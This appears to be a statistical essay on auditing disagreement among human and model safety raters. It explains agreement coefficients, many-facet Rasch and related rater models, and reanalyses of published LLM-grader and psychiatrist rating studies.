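Whether C is a bad rater in practice depends on the cutoff. Suppose the team escalates answers that score 5 or more. A and B both escalate the right two, while C escalates item 2 by mistake and misses item 3. If the cutoff is 7, only item 4 should be escalated. C then makes every decision correctly, A escalates one answer too many, and B misses item 4.

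### Objections to treating disagreement as error

The book illustrates bias and noise with shots at a target, but Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, argues that criminal sentencing has no bullseye. Punishment has several purposes, including deterrence, retribution and reform, and judges can legitimately weigh them differently. So two different sentences don't show that either judge made a mistake, and the average sentence has no special authority. The sentencing data support Kay on this. When Clancy and colleagues asked judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, a majority chose the same purpose in only three of the 16 cases.

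The authors have partly conceded the point. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) quotes their admission that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", which have no true value to measure error against. They also define noise as *unwanted* variability. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, so at least one must be wrong. The remaining complaint in the sentencing case is about fairness, since a defendant's years in prison shouldn't depend on which judge was free that day. The noise term measures that dependence whether or not a correct sentence exists.

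I think safety rating falls between the two examples, if a company's policy is specific enough. A policy that forbids naming a lock-picking device sets the correct answer, so raters who disagree about it are making errors relative to the policy, whereas a question about how offensive a joke is doesn't set one. A team should decide which differences between raters it doesn't want before it runs the audit, because afterwards it will be tempted to call the inconvenient ones noise.

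Kay also objects that the mean minimises error only because of the choice to measure error by squares. This is correct, since the median minimises absolute error instead. But only part of the argument depends on that choice. By the triangle inequality, the absolute error of a panel's mean is never larger than the average of its members' absolute errors. Squaring adds the exact split of error into bias and noise.

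The objection that some errors are worse than others is harder to answer. Prospect cites the book's own example of an elevator company, for which underestimating the maximum load is costly but overestimating it would be catastrophic. Squared error treats the two alike. Suppose an answer deserves a 6 for harm, the cutoff is 5, and three raters give it 3, 4 and 6. Their average squared error is 4.33. If they all moved to their mean of 4.33, the squared error would fall to 2.78, an improvement by the error equation. But one of the three raters would have flagged the answer before the change, and none would afterwards. Reducing noise while a bias remains can make the team consistently wrong about the items that matter most.

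Sentencing in the United States shows a similar limit. According to strategy+business, variation between judges fell after a 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and disparity doubled after the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005. Rules can reduce noise, but a drop in variance doesn't show whether the more uniform sentences were better.

Kay's broadest complaint is that professions learn through differences of judgment, which audits and checklists would suppress. Mishra, reviewing the book, adds that audits cost money and that tight control can hurt morale. Sibony agrees that reducing noise isn't always worth the cost. These are better arguments against enforcing uniformity than against measuring disagreement. Kay accepts that judges benefit from knowing what other judges have done in similar cases, and an audit provides that information.

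### Designing an audit for safety raters

Before scoring begins, the organiser should ask the team's managers to write down how much disagreement they expect, so that they can't decide later that they knew all along. The insurance result was striking mainly because the executives had expected so little disagreement.

The cases should cover the whole range of severity, from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, with extra cases near the cutoff. Cases at the ends of the scale are easy to score, so good overall results can hide errors in the middle. For example, C's scores correlate with the reference at 0.87 over all four items, but C ranks items 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

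It also helps to vary the features of the cases systematically. Clancy and colleagues gave each feature two extreme values and balanced them across the 16 cases, so they could trace disagreement to the type of crime. A safety team could cross two topics (drugs and self-harm), two levels of detail and two stated purposes (innocent and malicious). With several answers for each of the eight combinations, the organiser could find out whether raters differ because some react strongly to technical detail or because some give more weight to the user's stated purpose.

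Raters then need to work independently, without seeing one another's scores, a model grader's score or the name of the system that wrote the answer. Sibony says that when the boss speaks first, everyone else drifts towards the boss's answer, and the disagreement disappears before anyone can measure it. Kahneman suggests that a case conference, where colleagues discuss a difficult case, would be an ideal setting for an audit if each person wrote down a judgment beforehand. For a safety team, this means collecting all the scores before discussing the cases with the widest spread.

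The team should show raters some cases again without telling them, far enough apart that they don't recognise the repeats. Otherwise it can't tell a rater with unusual views from an erratic one, and the two need different treatment. Repeats are also better than guessing at the causes of inconsistency. Kay points out, for example, that a famous finding that judges are harsher before lunch did not survive further scrutiny. Model graders also need repeats. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, describe algorithms as noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs, but a language model that samples its words at random can give the same answer two different scores.

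For a dozen raters, a workable audit might have 40 cases that everybody scores, with ten of them repeated two weeks later, for 600 ratings in all. If pattern noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, 40 cases are enough to estimate a rater's average to within about 0.6 points (1.96 × 2 / √40). The repeats would give 120 pairs for estimating the team's occasion noise. Each rater would have only ten pairs, too few to call any one person erratic unless their scores changed a lot between rounds.

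An audit is easiest to analyse when every rater scores every case, but that can be too expensive. In that case the raters still need to be linked through shared cases. If Ana and Ben score one batch of answers while Carl and Dina score another, a gap between the two pairs may only reflect differences between the batches, unless the team assigned the answers at random. To check a design, the organiser can draw a line between the names of any two raters who share cases. If no path of lines connects two raters, the organiser cannot compare them.

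Two raters can be compared only if a chain of shared cases connects them, and the comparison becomes less precise as the chain gets longer. Suppose Ana and Ben share 25 cases, Ben and Carl share another 25, and Carl and Dina share another 25. If the gap between two raters varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 2 points, each link has a standard error of 2 / √25 = 0.4. Comparing Ana with Dina takes three links, so the standard error is 0.4 × √3, or about 0.7. If all four had scored the same 25 cases, the standard error would be 0.4 for any pair, and the team would have needed 100 ratings instead of 150. The chain covers three times as many different cases, which may be useful for other reasons. Giving all raters a common set of cases, plus separate cases for each, is usually a good compromise.

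### What the agreement statistics miss

Most teams will summarise the audit with an agreement coefficient. The common coefficients measure different things, and all of them can be computed for the three raters above.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Adding two points to every score or stretching the scale doesn't change it. A and B each have a correlation of 0.89 with the reference and 1.00 with each other, although A scores every item two points higher than B.

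Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected if each kept the same set of scores but dealt them out to the items at random. With quadratic weights, the usual choice for ordered scales, it equals

1 − (mean squared difference) / (variance of X + variance of Y + squared difference of their means)

For A and the reference, this is 1 − 2 / (4 + 5 + 1) = 0.80. For C it is 1 − 4 / (13 + 5 + 0) = 0.78. C's squared errors are twice as large as A's, but C's scores are also much more spread out, which raises the disagreement expected by chance and nearly offsets the larger errors. The weights also matter, since plain kappa, which gives credit only for exact matches, is 0.33 for A and −0.14 for C.

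Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar comparison, but it pools all the scores to calculate the expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits an audit where the raters' items only partly overlap. The version used here treats the steps of the scale as equal in size.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items. It has two main forms:

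consistency = item variance / (item variance + pattern variance)

absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + level variance + pattern variance)

The consistency form of the ICC leaves out level noise, so A and B score a perfect 1.00. The absolute-agreement form counts it, and their score falls to 0.73. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the form, a safety team can't tell whether the figure accounts for level noise.

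| Statistic | A and reference | B and reference | C and reference | A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Mean squared difference | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

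(C's ICC is higher for absolute agreement than for consistency only because, with four items, the estimated level variance comes out below zero. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero would give 0.78 for both.)

Only the mean difference distinguishes A from B. Every coefficient in the table is the same for both, because none reflects the direction of an error. But the mean difference makes C look perfect. Except for the consistency ICC, C's coefficients are within about 0.03 of A's and B's, even though C's squared error is double theirs.

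Statistics for the whole panel hide even more. Alpha for the three raters together is 0.52, which many teams would call poor, yet the raters' average is right on every item. Both forms of the ICC are 0.57, and their equality suggests that the raters have no level differences, even though A is always two points above B. The calculation judges the differences between raters' averages against the pattern noise of the whole panel. Two-thirds of that noise comes from C, so C's erratic ratings hide the constant difference between A and B.

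A sensible report would give each rater's mean difference and mean squared difference, and the number of items the rater put on the wrong side of the cutoff in each direction. The coefficient should depend on how the team uses the scores. If the team only ranks answers scored by the same rater, a constant difference between raters is harmless and the consistency ICC is appropriate. If it compares scores from different raters, or applies a fixed cutoff to them, it needs a coefficient that measures absolute agreement.

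### Two model graders with good overall figures

To evaluate an AI counsellor, *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two graduate students with psychology-related training and a model grader, Gemini-3, score 522 counselling dialogues from three systems. All three raters gave every dialogue four scores from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa was 0.675 between the two students. The grader agreed with each student more closely than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.770 for Human A and 0.877 for Human B.

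The grader's scores differed from Human A's by an average of −0.022 points, which is close to zero. By system, the average differences were +0.009 for PsychAgent, +0.096 for Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model, and −0.170 for TheraMind, another counselling system. Yang and colleagues note that the overall average conceals this variation. The differences are small on a five-point scale, but so are the gaps between the systems. Human A put Qwen3-Max ahead of TheraMind by 0.20 points, while the grader put it ahead by 0.47. Adding 0.022 to every grader score would remove the overall bias but leave the grader's gap at 0.47. All three raters ranked the systems in the same order, so the error didn't change the winner here, though it could have if the systems had been closer.

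The study has no reference, only other raters, so it can't show that this is the grader's bias. Human B was slightly more generous than Human A overall but about 0.09 points harsher on TheraMind, so Human A may have liked TheraMind more than most people would. The kappas are also hard to interpret because about four-fifths of each rater's scores were 4s and 5s. When scores bunch together like this, less disagreement is expected by chance, so small differences lower kappa a lot. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low agreement between the two people (0.546) on how well the counsellor perceived the client's feelings.

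*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked a model grader that scores legal answers for correctness from 1 to 5. Two annotators with legal training scored 120 of the answers, 20 from each of six systems, without seeing which system wrote each answer or what score the grader gave it. The pooled correlation with the grader was 0.846, above the minimum of 0.80 set in advance, and the weighted kappa was 0.845, above its preset minimum of 0.60.

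But the breakdown by score shows 0% exact agreement on the nine answers the grader scored 4, because both annotators gave all nine a 5. (The published table also lists 0% agreement within one point for these answers, which must be a mistake, since 4 and 5 are one point apart.) The pooled figures barely reflect this because the grader gave 99 of the 120 answers a 1 or a 5. A coefficient calculated from such a sample mostly measures whether the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

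The broken band does not harm the paper's main results, because a 4 and a 5 both count as a pass. The band below the pass mark is more worrying, though it contains only the six answers that the grader gave a 2. For a third of them, each annotator's score was at least two points away, which on this scale means a 4 or a 5. The annotator therefore passed an answer that the grader had failed.

On average, the grader also scored answers from one competitor, LangGraph, 0.75 points lower than the annotators did, and GANDR's own answers 0.20 to 0.35 points higher. Weighted kappa for LangGraph was still 0.78. With only 20 answers per system, one answer that the grader marks 1 and an annotator marks 5 moves the average by 0.2 points, so four such answers could produce the LangGraph gap. Because Qian and colleagues selected the answers partly by the grader's scores, the sample can't show which system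 is better. But it does show that a grader can meet a preset kappa threshold for every system while scoring one of them an average of 0.75 points lower than annotators do.

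## Fitting a model that separates raters from items

When Ana and Ben score mostly different answers, Ben's average may be lower because he is harsher or because he received worse answers. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two explanations by estimating answer quality and rater severity together. Linacre published it in 1989, and examiners have since applied it to essays, speaking tests and medical exams.

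Eckes's guide for the Council of Europe, *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), shows that raters with similar raw averages can differ in strictness. Eighteen raters scored 307 essays by learners of German on a scale coded from 2 to 5, with two raters for most essays. Rater 10 gave an average of 3.48 and Rater 14 an average of 3.45, but Rater 14 had received better essays. For an essay of average quality, the model's expected score is 3.94 from Rater 10 and only 3.15 from Rater 14. The expected scores of the harshest and most lenient raters differed by 1.23 points, more than a whole level of the scale, even though the raters had been trained extensively.

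### The model, term by term

For each rating, the model predicts the odds that the rater chose score *k* rather than the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the item, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the severity of the rater and τ_k the rating scale's threshold for score *k*. A criterion is difficult if answers rarely score well on it, whoever the rater is. When θ − δ − ρ equals τ_k, scores *k* and *k* − 1 are equally likely. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds, so adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

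In an invented example, a team scores safety from 0 to 3 and counts 2 or above as safe. The thresholds are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the criterion has difficulty 0, and an answer has quality 1. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of each score against the one below it are 2.5, 1 and −0.5. These give probabilities of 2%, 18%, 50% and 30% for the four scores, so the rater calls the answer safe 80% of the time. For a rater one logit more severe, the probabilities are 9%, 41%, 41% and 9%, so that rater calls the same answer safe only 50% of the time.

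The severity term ρ in the formula measures a rater's reluctance to give the next higher score, so its meaning depends on the direction of the scale. A high ρ means harshness on a safety or quality scale, but leniency on a harm scale, where higher scores are worse. This is why a "severe" grader in Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hateful comments flags fewer of them. A team that wants severity to mean harshness on every scale can reverse its harm scores before fitting the model. Printing each rater's raw average next to the estimate is a quick way to catch a sign error.

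### Why the pooled curve is flatter than its members'

With only two categories there is one threshold, and we can set both it and the criterion's difficulty to zero. The probability of a yes is then 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − ρ)). Suppose Ana and Ben both answer "Is this safe?", and Ana's severity is −1 logit while Ben's is +1.

| Item quality | Ben | Ana | Average of the two | Rater of severity 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
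| −2 | 5% | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 84% | 88% |

For an item at 0, the average matches the middling rater exactly, so a check that used only such items would show no problem with the team. Away from 0, the average is too close to 50%. When quality rises from 0 to 2, each rater's log-odds rise by 2, but the log-odds of the average rise by only 1.67. The pooled curve is therefore flatter than any individual rater's under this model. Both members of the team are equally good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones and differ only in how strict they are, but an analyst who fitted one curve to the stacked table might conclude that the team is poor at telling them apart.

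The model can measure the gap between Ana and Ben without knowing how good any answer is. If they judge independently, the chance that Ana says yes and Ben says no, divided by the chance of the reverse, is

e^(θ + 1) / e^(θ − 1) = e² ≈ 7.4

The quality θ cancels, so when they disagree on an answer, Ana should be the one saying yes about 88% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad. If they disagree on 100 answers and Ana says yes to 88 of them, the estimated gap is log(88 / 12), or about 2 logits.

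Fitting software extends this reasoning to all the raters, items and criteria at once. It looks for values at which the expected total score of every rater and item equals the observed total. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from the makers of a widely used program, notes that the calculation uses only existing ratings, so nobody has to guess how Ana would have rated the answers that only Ben saw.

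### Scale use, fit and interactions

A single severity value can't describe centrality, a rater's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, so the analyst gives each rater their own thresholds. Uto and Ueno show in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* that the wider the gap between two neighbouring thresholds, the more often the rater uses the category between them. In the invented safety scale, an answer of quality 3 gets the top score 81% of the time from a rater with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. A rater of equal severity with thresholds at −3, 0 and 3 gives it the top score only 49% of the time. Analysts usually summarise a rater's thresholds by their standard deviation, and a large value indicates centrality.

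Estimating separate thresholds for each rater takes a lot of data. Linacre's guideline, repeated in the Council of Europe guide, is at least 30 ratings for each rater, item or criterion and at least 10 in each category. With separate thresholds, it makes sense to apply the minimum of 10 per category to each rater. A rater who gives the highest harm score to one answer in 200 would need to rate about 2,000 answers to reach it.

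Fit statistics measure how predictable a rater is once the model has allowed for severity. For every rating *x*, the model supplies an expected score *e* and a variance *w*. The two standard statistics are

outfit = average of (x − e)² / w

infit = Σ (x − e)² / Σ w

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Outfit reacts strongly to a few very surprising ratings, while infit reacts strongly to many moderately surprising ones. Suppose a rater says yes or no to 20 answers, and 19 of the ratings vary about as much as expected, with a variance of 0.2 each. The twentieth is a no to an answer that should get a yes 95% of the time. That one rating raises outfit to about 1.9 but infit only to 1.2.

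Linacre suggests accepting infit values from 0.5 to 1.5, and others prefer 0.7 to 1.3. A high value indicates an erratic rater or some unusual items. A low value means the ratings are too predictable, which can come from centrality, halo or copying a colleague. In the German data, Raters 09 and 15 were equally severe, at 1.21 logits, but their infit values were 0.81 and 1.39. Even after correcting both for severity, Rater 15's scores would be noticeably less dependable than Rater 09's.

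An interaction term lets a rater's severity change with the criterion, the topic or the system being scored, which captures the part of pattern noise that repeats. In the German data, 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion departed clearly from the model's predictions, when two or three would be expected by chance. Raters were harsher than usual on one criterion and more lenient on another. A safety team could use the same term to find a rater who overstates risk on drugs and understates it on self-harm.

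Analysts can also group the residuals (the differences *x* − *e*) by item. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model separately to eight people and to 17 small open-weight model graders, who had all scored the same 1,600 news summaries. They averaged the size of the residuals for each summary and criterion, and the averages for people and graders had a correlation of only 0.15. They counted a judgment as hard for a panel if its average was above that panel's median. By this measure, 75% of the consistency judgments were hard for the graders and 51% were hard for people, compared with 35% and 57% of the coherence judgments. Large residuals can reflect disagreement or a badly fitting model as well as difficulty, but a team can use them to choose which items to check first.

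### A reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applied the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for a 2020 study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, for 6,312 ratings in all. The summaries came from 19 sources. Most were language models trained in different ways, and the others were human-written reference summaries and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

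At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. Weighted kappa on these was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. For factual accuracy, raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time but differed by more than one point 22.6% of the time. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s and rarely used the low end of the scale. The skew could mean that the summaries were good or that the raters couldn't tell the levels apart.

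The rater estimates show that Raters 02, 06 and 08 were consistently lenient, while Raters 04, 10 and 12 were mostly severe and did not favor 7s as the others did. Rater 10's thresholds were also very widely spread for many of the systems, a sign of centrality. (One sentence in the paper describes a central rater's thresholds as compressed, but the paper's own rule and Uto and Ueno's analysis both imply the opposite.) The paper suggests flagging raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on each measure. This rule will always flag somebody, even when the raters barely differ, so a manager should also look at the size of the estimates.

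The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. On raw averages, the best model was T5, which had learned from example summaries, followed by another model trained on examples and then one that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A related statistical model without rater terms moved the human-feedback system up to second place. With the rater terms included, two human-feedback systems took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human-written references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe and central raters, including Rater 10, had scored the system that rose.

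This explanation is hard to reconcile with the design. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would lower every system's average by a similar amount and leave the order mostly unchanged. Part of the change also appeared before the model included rater terms, so that part must come from switching from raw scores to logits.

The new ranking is also in doubt because they fitted the model to each system separately, after a version that included all the systems could not be estimated. Each fit has its own zero point, so the results are comparable only if the raters' average severity is the same in every fit. Each pairing of rater and system also has only about 22 ratings on average. The paper calls its results a "proof-of-concept", and it has no outside standard to show that the adjusted ranking is the better one. The finding about Rater 10 is more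 secure than the new ranking because it recurs across many systems and is consistent with the raw scores.

### Models with other assumptions

The basic Rasch model assumes that raters differ in severity but are equally consistent. Uto and Ueno drop this assumption by giving each rater a consistency value as well as a severity and a set of thresholds. The extra flexibility helps when raters are diverse, but a model with fewer terms gives more precise estimates if its assumptions hold.

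*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian regression instead. It models an answer's position on a hidden scale as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the grader, an effect for the system that wrote the answer and any other terms the analyst adds. Cutpoints then convert that position into a score from 1 to 10. Rasch analysis estimates the quality of each answer, whereas the regression can work with averages for systems or questions. It can also easily include other properties, such as the answer's length or whether the grader and the system come from the same model family. A positive grader effect means higher scores, so on a quality scale its sign is the reverse of Rasch severity.

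In one example, Dubois and colleagues use simulated scores to explain a poor agreement figure. Two systems answer each of four questions 25 times, and people and model graders score every answer. Krippendorff's alpha comes out below zero, which is worse than chance. The fitted regression shows that people give consistently higher scores than the model graders, while the terms for particular graders on particular questions are close to zero. When Dubois and colleagues subtract each grader's effect from the predictions and recompute alpha, it rises substantially, so most of the disagreement was a constant shift in scores. If alpha had stayed low, the graders would have disagreed about which answers were better, which is a harder problem. The example shows what the method can recover, but because the scores are simulated, it doesn't show how often real disagreement is this simple.

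The Rasch model also treats each rating as independent evidence about an answer's quality. This becomes awkward when many raters score the same answer, because a hundred raters would fix its quality almost exactly. A hierarchical rater model assumes instead that each answer has a true category under the rubric, which raters report with error. A second level of the model connects true categories to the underlying trait. More raters then help determine an answer's category, but learning about the trait takes more answers. For yes-or-no items, *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) derives a simple measure of a rater's capability in such a model. The measure is the chance that the rater says yes when the true category is yes, minus the chance that the rater says yes when it is no.

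Signal-detection models separate a rater's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the cutoff at which the rater says yes. Suppose one reviewer flags 84% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, while another flags 69% and 7%. Under the standard model, which assumes normally distributed impressions, both reviewers have the same ability, with average impressions of harmful and harmless answers about two standard deviations apart, but the second demands more evidence before flagging. Lowering the second reviewer's cutoff would make the two identical, so retraining that reviewer to recognise harm would not address the difference. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) draws on this idea to assess how well safety raters' scores distinguish more severe violations from less severe ones.

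The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater an error table instead of using an underlying scale. The table lists how often the rater chooses each label for items of each true category. Because the true categories are unknown at the start, the procedure described in *DAiSEE* (2016) first estimates them from the raters' votes, then uses those estimates to calculate each rater's error rates. It uses the error rates to improve the estimated categories, and repeats the cycle until the estimates barely change.

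To combine votes, the model multiplies each category's base rate by the probability of every rater's vote given that category. Suppose 20% of answers are harmful. Rater A flags 90% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones, and rater B flags 50% and 2%. If only A flags an answer, the two products are

harmful: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.090

harmless: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.235

If only A flags an item, the probability of harm is 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.235), or 28%. If only B flags it, the probability is 47%. The vote share is 50% in both cases, but a flag from B is stronger evidence of harm because B rarely raises a false alarm. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the model to yes-or-no verdicts from model graders and uses the remaining uncertainty to rank items by their risk of error.

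Error tables can describe lopsided mistakes that a single severity value can't, such as when a rater confuses 3s with 4s but never 1s with 2s. They also require estimating more numbers, 20 for each rater on a five-point scale. The model has no term for difficulty, so it treats a blatant violation and a borderline one as equally easy to recognise. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, which has one ability value per rater and one difficulty value per item. GLAD accounts for hard items but assumes that a rater's errors are symmetric, so it would miss the difference between A's false alarms and B's omissions.

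Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if raters' errors are independent within each category, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models with shared training data violate it. The number of raters matters too. With yes-or-no labels, two raters produce only three independent frequencies, while the model has five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each rater. Three raters produce seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two model classifiers to combine, so it needed its 400 human labels, which set the starting values.

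### Preference choices

Asking raters to choose between two answers removes one of these problems. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard one for such data, the log-odds of preferring answer *i* to answer *j* are the difference between their scores, s_i − s_j. If a rater is harsh by a constant amount ρ, the difference is

(s_i − ρ) − (s_j − ρ) = s_i − s_j

The severity cancels, so Ana and Ben would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Everything that isn't a constant offset remains.

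Raters can differ in consistency, for example. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a version of the model that multiplies the difference between two answers by a separate factor γ for each rater. If one answer is better by 1 logit, a rater with γ = 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and a rater with γ = 0.5 prefers it only 62% of the time. The curve from their pooled choices again describes neither rater.

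Position bias can look like inconsistency. Suppose a grader adds 1 logit to whichever answer comes first, and one answer is better by 2 logits. The grader prefers the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. The average is 84%, compared with 88% without the bias. Ana and Ben had the same two figures, but here one grader produces both. *OSCAR* (2026) calculates that a grader with a true sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1 appears to have a sensitivity of 0.528 when the model leaves out position. Including position recovers the true value. A team therefore needs to record the order in which the answers appeared, or it may dismiss a grader whose bias it could have corrected.

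*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the Bradley–Terry model predicts reversed choices between two nearly equal answers, while a reversal when one answer is clearly better is strong evidence of error. Ordinary agreement rates count both reversals equally, so two teams with the same rate could differ greatly in reliability if one of them had mostly close pairs.

Raters can also weigh criteria differently, and comparing answers doesn't cancel that difference either. Suppose Ana and Ben both give answer X 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and answer Y 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. Ana weighs the criteria equally and prefers X, by 2.0 to 1.5. Ben gives safety 80% of the weight and prefers Y, by 1.8 to 1.4. A model that allows only for differences in reliability, like the one in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026),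 can wrongly classify whichever of them is in the minority as an unreliable judge.

Pooled preferences can be inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. If three raters rank three answers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, two-to-one majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Bradley–Terry scores can't represent this cycle, and the model would give all three answers equal scores. Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate preference for each pair, which makes the cycles visible.

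*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared scores with pairwise choices for judging visual appeal. When annotators gave scores from 1 to 5, their averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. When they compared items in pairs, their rankings were closer to the consensus, with a lowest correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for scores. But their share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. Pairwise choices reduced the differences in scale use, and some of the remaining differences shifted to when annotators called two items equal.

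### What a fitted model cannot detect

Severity estimates are relative to the panel. Adding the same number to every θ and every ρ leaves the predictions unchanged, so software has to fix a zero point, usually by making the raters' severities average zero. If everyone on the team became 1 logit harsher overnight, the estimated quality of every answer would fall by 1 logit. In the German data, Raters 13 and 16 agreed better than almost any other pair, with a weighted kappa of 0.67, because they were the two harshest of the 18. On a panel of only those two, both would have had severities close to zero.

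The remedy is an outside anchor, such as items whose quality the analyst fixes in advance using expert scores. Sachdeva and Boudol anchored their model graders to a scale built from human ratings, so each grader's severity is measured relative to the human raters. Any error in the anchors carries over to every estimate that depends on them.

A shared error on particular items is harder to notice than a general shift, because the model includes it in its estimates of the items' quality. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports 51 items that all nine model judges got wrong. Where they all chose the same wrong label, no comparison among the nine could have revealed the error. High reliability does not rule out such errors. Cong and colleagues' quality estimates from 17 graders had a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for estimates from people, but the correlation between the two sets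 was only 0.37. The graders distinguished the summaries very consistently, but often ranked them differently from people.

The standard model also assumes that a rater's severity stays the same. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), severity may differ from one subject to another, and it may also drift over a session or depend on what the rater has just scored. A rater who starts harsh and ends lenient can get a severity estimate of zero.

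A design can meet the formal requirement that raters be linked and still link them weakly. In the German study, the 17 regular raters formed three groups that had no essays in common. Rater 06 connected the groups by scoring two of each rater's essays. One group contained only Raters 02 and 04, so comparing them with the other raters depended on at most four essays and on Rater 06 scoring those essays as usual. The software's output still lists a severity to two decimal places for all 18 raters.

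## Human safety raters and red-teamers: error, scale use or a different view

A fitted model can show that Ben scores answers a point lower than Ana, but not why. He may have misread the policy, which would be an error. His 1 may mean the same as Ana's 2, in which case they agree about the answers but use the scale differently. Or he may think naming a lock-picking device is more dangerous than Ana does. Retraining would fix a misreading, and rescaling his scores would fix a difference in scale use. But if Ben has a different view of the danger, either remedy would replace his opinion with someone else's.

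### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most detailed evidence on this comes from the three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, some blunt and some indirect, and collected 90 answers each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The messages covered ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. After their 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists independently scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

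Agreement was poor on all eight factors, by a common guideline that puts the cutoff for poor at 0.40. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, in the form that treats consistently higher or lower scoring as disagreement, ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the answer explains the chatbot's limits and advises professional help) to 0.30 for active listening. For all factors together, it was 0.27 for a single rater and 0.53 for the average of the three psychiatrists' scores. By the standard formula, it would take the average of nine such raters to reach 0.75, the same guideline's threshold for excellent agreement.

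The disagreement looks milder in points, as a psychiatrist's score differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by about half a point on average. The coefficient is low partly because most answers scored fairly well, so the scores bunched together.

The average deviation was higher for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points) than for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566), although the paper's abstract says that suicide and self-harm produced the widest disagreement. ADHD had the lowest average, 0.461, which was 0.137 points below suicide (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). This only weakly supports a ranking of topics, because each risk had only 36 answers and a comparison with the lowest of ten averages will often look significant by chance. It's still worrying that the psychiatrists agreed no better on suicide than on the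 other topics, since mistakes there can be fatal.

Much of the disagreement was in level:

| Factor | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
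| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| All eight | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

On boundaries, A's average was 1.69 points above C's, on a scale that spans four points. C was the strictest on only some of the factors, although the paper describes C as consistently the strictest. Without boundaries and empathy, C's average is 4.01, above B's 3.82.

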